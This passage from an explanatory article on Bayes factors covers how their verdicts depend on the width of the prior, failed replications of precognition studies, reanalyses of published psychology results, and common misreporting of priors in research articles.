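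Replication was more informative than any of these calculations. In *Correcting the Past*, Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012) repeated the procedure of the last two experiments seven times with 3,289 participants and found no effect. Those two included Experiment 9, which had been the strongest result under both priors. Across all attempts to replicate them, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Supporters of precognition later pooled 90 experiments and obtained a Bayes factor above a billion, but neither hypothesis in such a test allows for selective reporting or flawed procedures, possibilities that Goldstein's imagined sceptic included.

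### Is the dependence on the prior a fault?

Many subjectivists think the Bayes factor should depend on the prior, because the hypothesis "there is an effect" makes no predictions until someone specifies how large the effect might be. Dienes and McLatchie (2017) argue in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses* that the same data can support different theories to different degrees, and that Bayes factors can reflect this while P values can't.

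*A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research* (Heck, Boehm et al., 2023) gives an example in which 26 of 40 people correctly guess which of two cards hides a picture. A believer in ESP expects a weak ability and spreads her prior evenly over success rates from 50% to 60%. The data favor her theory over pure guessing by 2.83 to 1. With a prior spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the ratio is only 1.16 to 1, because this prior also gives weight to results that didn't happen. If ESP had a prior probability of 10%, its posterior probability would be 24% with the first prior and 11% with the second.

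This reply is convincing when a theory predicts the size of an effect. A doctor who knows that similar drugs produce changes of around 0.2 has good reason to use τ = 0.2 in the 100-patient trial, and nobody has a good reason to use τ = 10. The reply is less helpful when a theory predicts only that some difference exists. The analyst then has to choose a width that the theory doesn't specify, and many use the default. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* criticizes this habit because researchers leave out what they know and don't choose their defaults to give well-calibrated inferences.

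Gelman argues that social science researchers should estimate the size of an effect rather than test whether it is exactly zero. Almost no effect in social science is exactly zero, he says, so evidence for or against that hypothesis tells them little. They can still ask whether the effect is negligible. In the 100-patient trial, using one continuous prior for μ, the probability that the effect lies between −0.1 and 0.1 is 13% with τ = 0.2 and 7% with both τ = 1 and τ = 10, so the reversal between the two wider priors disappears.

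Estimation is the better choice for most treatments and social policies, where the practical question is how large the effect is. It is less suitable for precognition, where most scientists expect an effect of exactly zero. A continuous prior gives that value a probability of zero, so no amount of data could confirm it. A test makes sense for such questions, and the analyst has to defend the width of her prior.

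### How often the verdict changes

Wagenmakers and two colleagues defend the default Cauchy prior in Bayesian Spectacles' *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated*, though they admit they used to worry about its width. They calculate that removing the half of the prior beyond 0.707 in either direction can at most double the Bayes factor for an effect. Choosing a one-sided test instead of a two-sided one has the same maximum influence. In their experience, changes to the statistical model or the treatment of outliers usually matter more. The calculation is correct, but it covers only this one change, and a much narrower prior can make more difference. A factor of two also matters a great deal when a result is near the borderline.

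The best direct evidence comes from Stefan and colleagues, who reanalyzed 1,710 published tests using both the default priors and those of their six experts.

| Default prior compared with each expert's prior | Same direction | Same category of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 855 t-tests | 88% to 98% | 82% to 90% |
| 855 correlations | 79% to 97% | 67% to 93% |

The categories are strong evidence for an effect, strong evidence against it and anything weaker. Replacing the default with an expert's prior reversed the direction of the evidence in 2% to 21% of the tests, depending on the expert, and changed the category in 7% to 33%. When the Bayes factors differed by large amounts, both were usually very large. For a correlation of 0.3 in 260 people, two experts' priors gave Bayes factors of 110,157 and 60,436. Both are strong evidence for an effect, so the difference doesn't matter in practice.

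These rates might be higher in fields with smaller effects. The median observed difference in the t-tests was 0.57 standard deviations, so many of the results were far from the borderline. The experts' priors differed from the default in both center and width, so the table doesn't isolate the influence of width.

A larger data set puts a firmer limit on how much the prior's width alone can matter. *Estimating the evidential value of significant results in psychological science* (Aczel, Palfi and Szaszi, 2017) reports default Bayes factors for 287,424 statistically significant results from psychology journals. About 55% were above 10 in favor of an effect, 21% were between 3 and 10, and 23% were between 1 and 3. The remaining 1% favored no effect. Tripling the width of a Cauchy prior can reduce the Bayes factor for an effect to no less than a third of its value. At least 76% of these results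 would therefore still favor an effect, and any that stopped doing so would be among the 23% with factors between 1 and 3.

Aczel and colleagues report that the overall pattern was similar under other priors. Part of their conclusion doesn't depend on the prior, because under the normal approximation a two-sided P value above about 0.03 can't produce a Bayes factor of 10 for an effect, even with a prior concentrated on exactly the observed value. The sample is limited, however, because it includes routine checks that an experiment worked as intended and leaves out nonsignificant results. For those results, the width of the prior can determine how strongly the data seem to support no effect.

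### How researchers misuse Bayes factors

A Bayes factor means little to a reader who doesn't know which prior was used. Yet among 167 psychology articles published since 2010 that used Bayes factors (not the 167 in van de Schoot's review), 30% didn't mention their priors and another 6% described them incompletely. About 35% justified the prior only by calling it the default.

Mistakes of interpretation were also common. Twenty percent of the articles treated the Bayes factor as the odds that a hypothesis is true, which is correct only if the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand. The 40 to 1 result for precognition shows how misleading this can be. Thirty-five percent used a Bayes factor to declare that an effect did or didn't exist, and 62% presented one as evidence for a hypothesis without naming the alternative. Overall, 89% of the articles contained at least one questionable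 practice. That total includes some loose wording that wouldn't mislead an expert, but a missing prior is a serious omission.

Authors could avoid much of this by reporting Bayes factors for a range of priors. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) proposes replacing the single Bayes factor with a curve showing how it changes with the prior. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* includes such an analysis for an effect in how people process sentences. The evidence for the effect was strongest with a prior standard deviation of 0.03 but weak even there, and the overall result was inconclusive. For the 100-patient trial, the curve would peak at 5.5 to 1 for an effect, at τ = 0.23, and would favor no effect above τ = 2.26. A reader could then decide whether effects of more than two standard deviations were ever believable.
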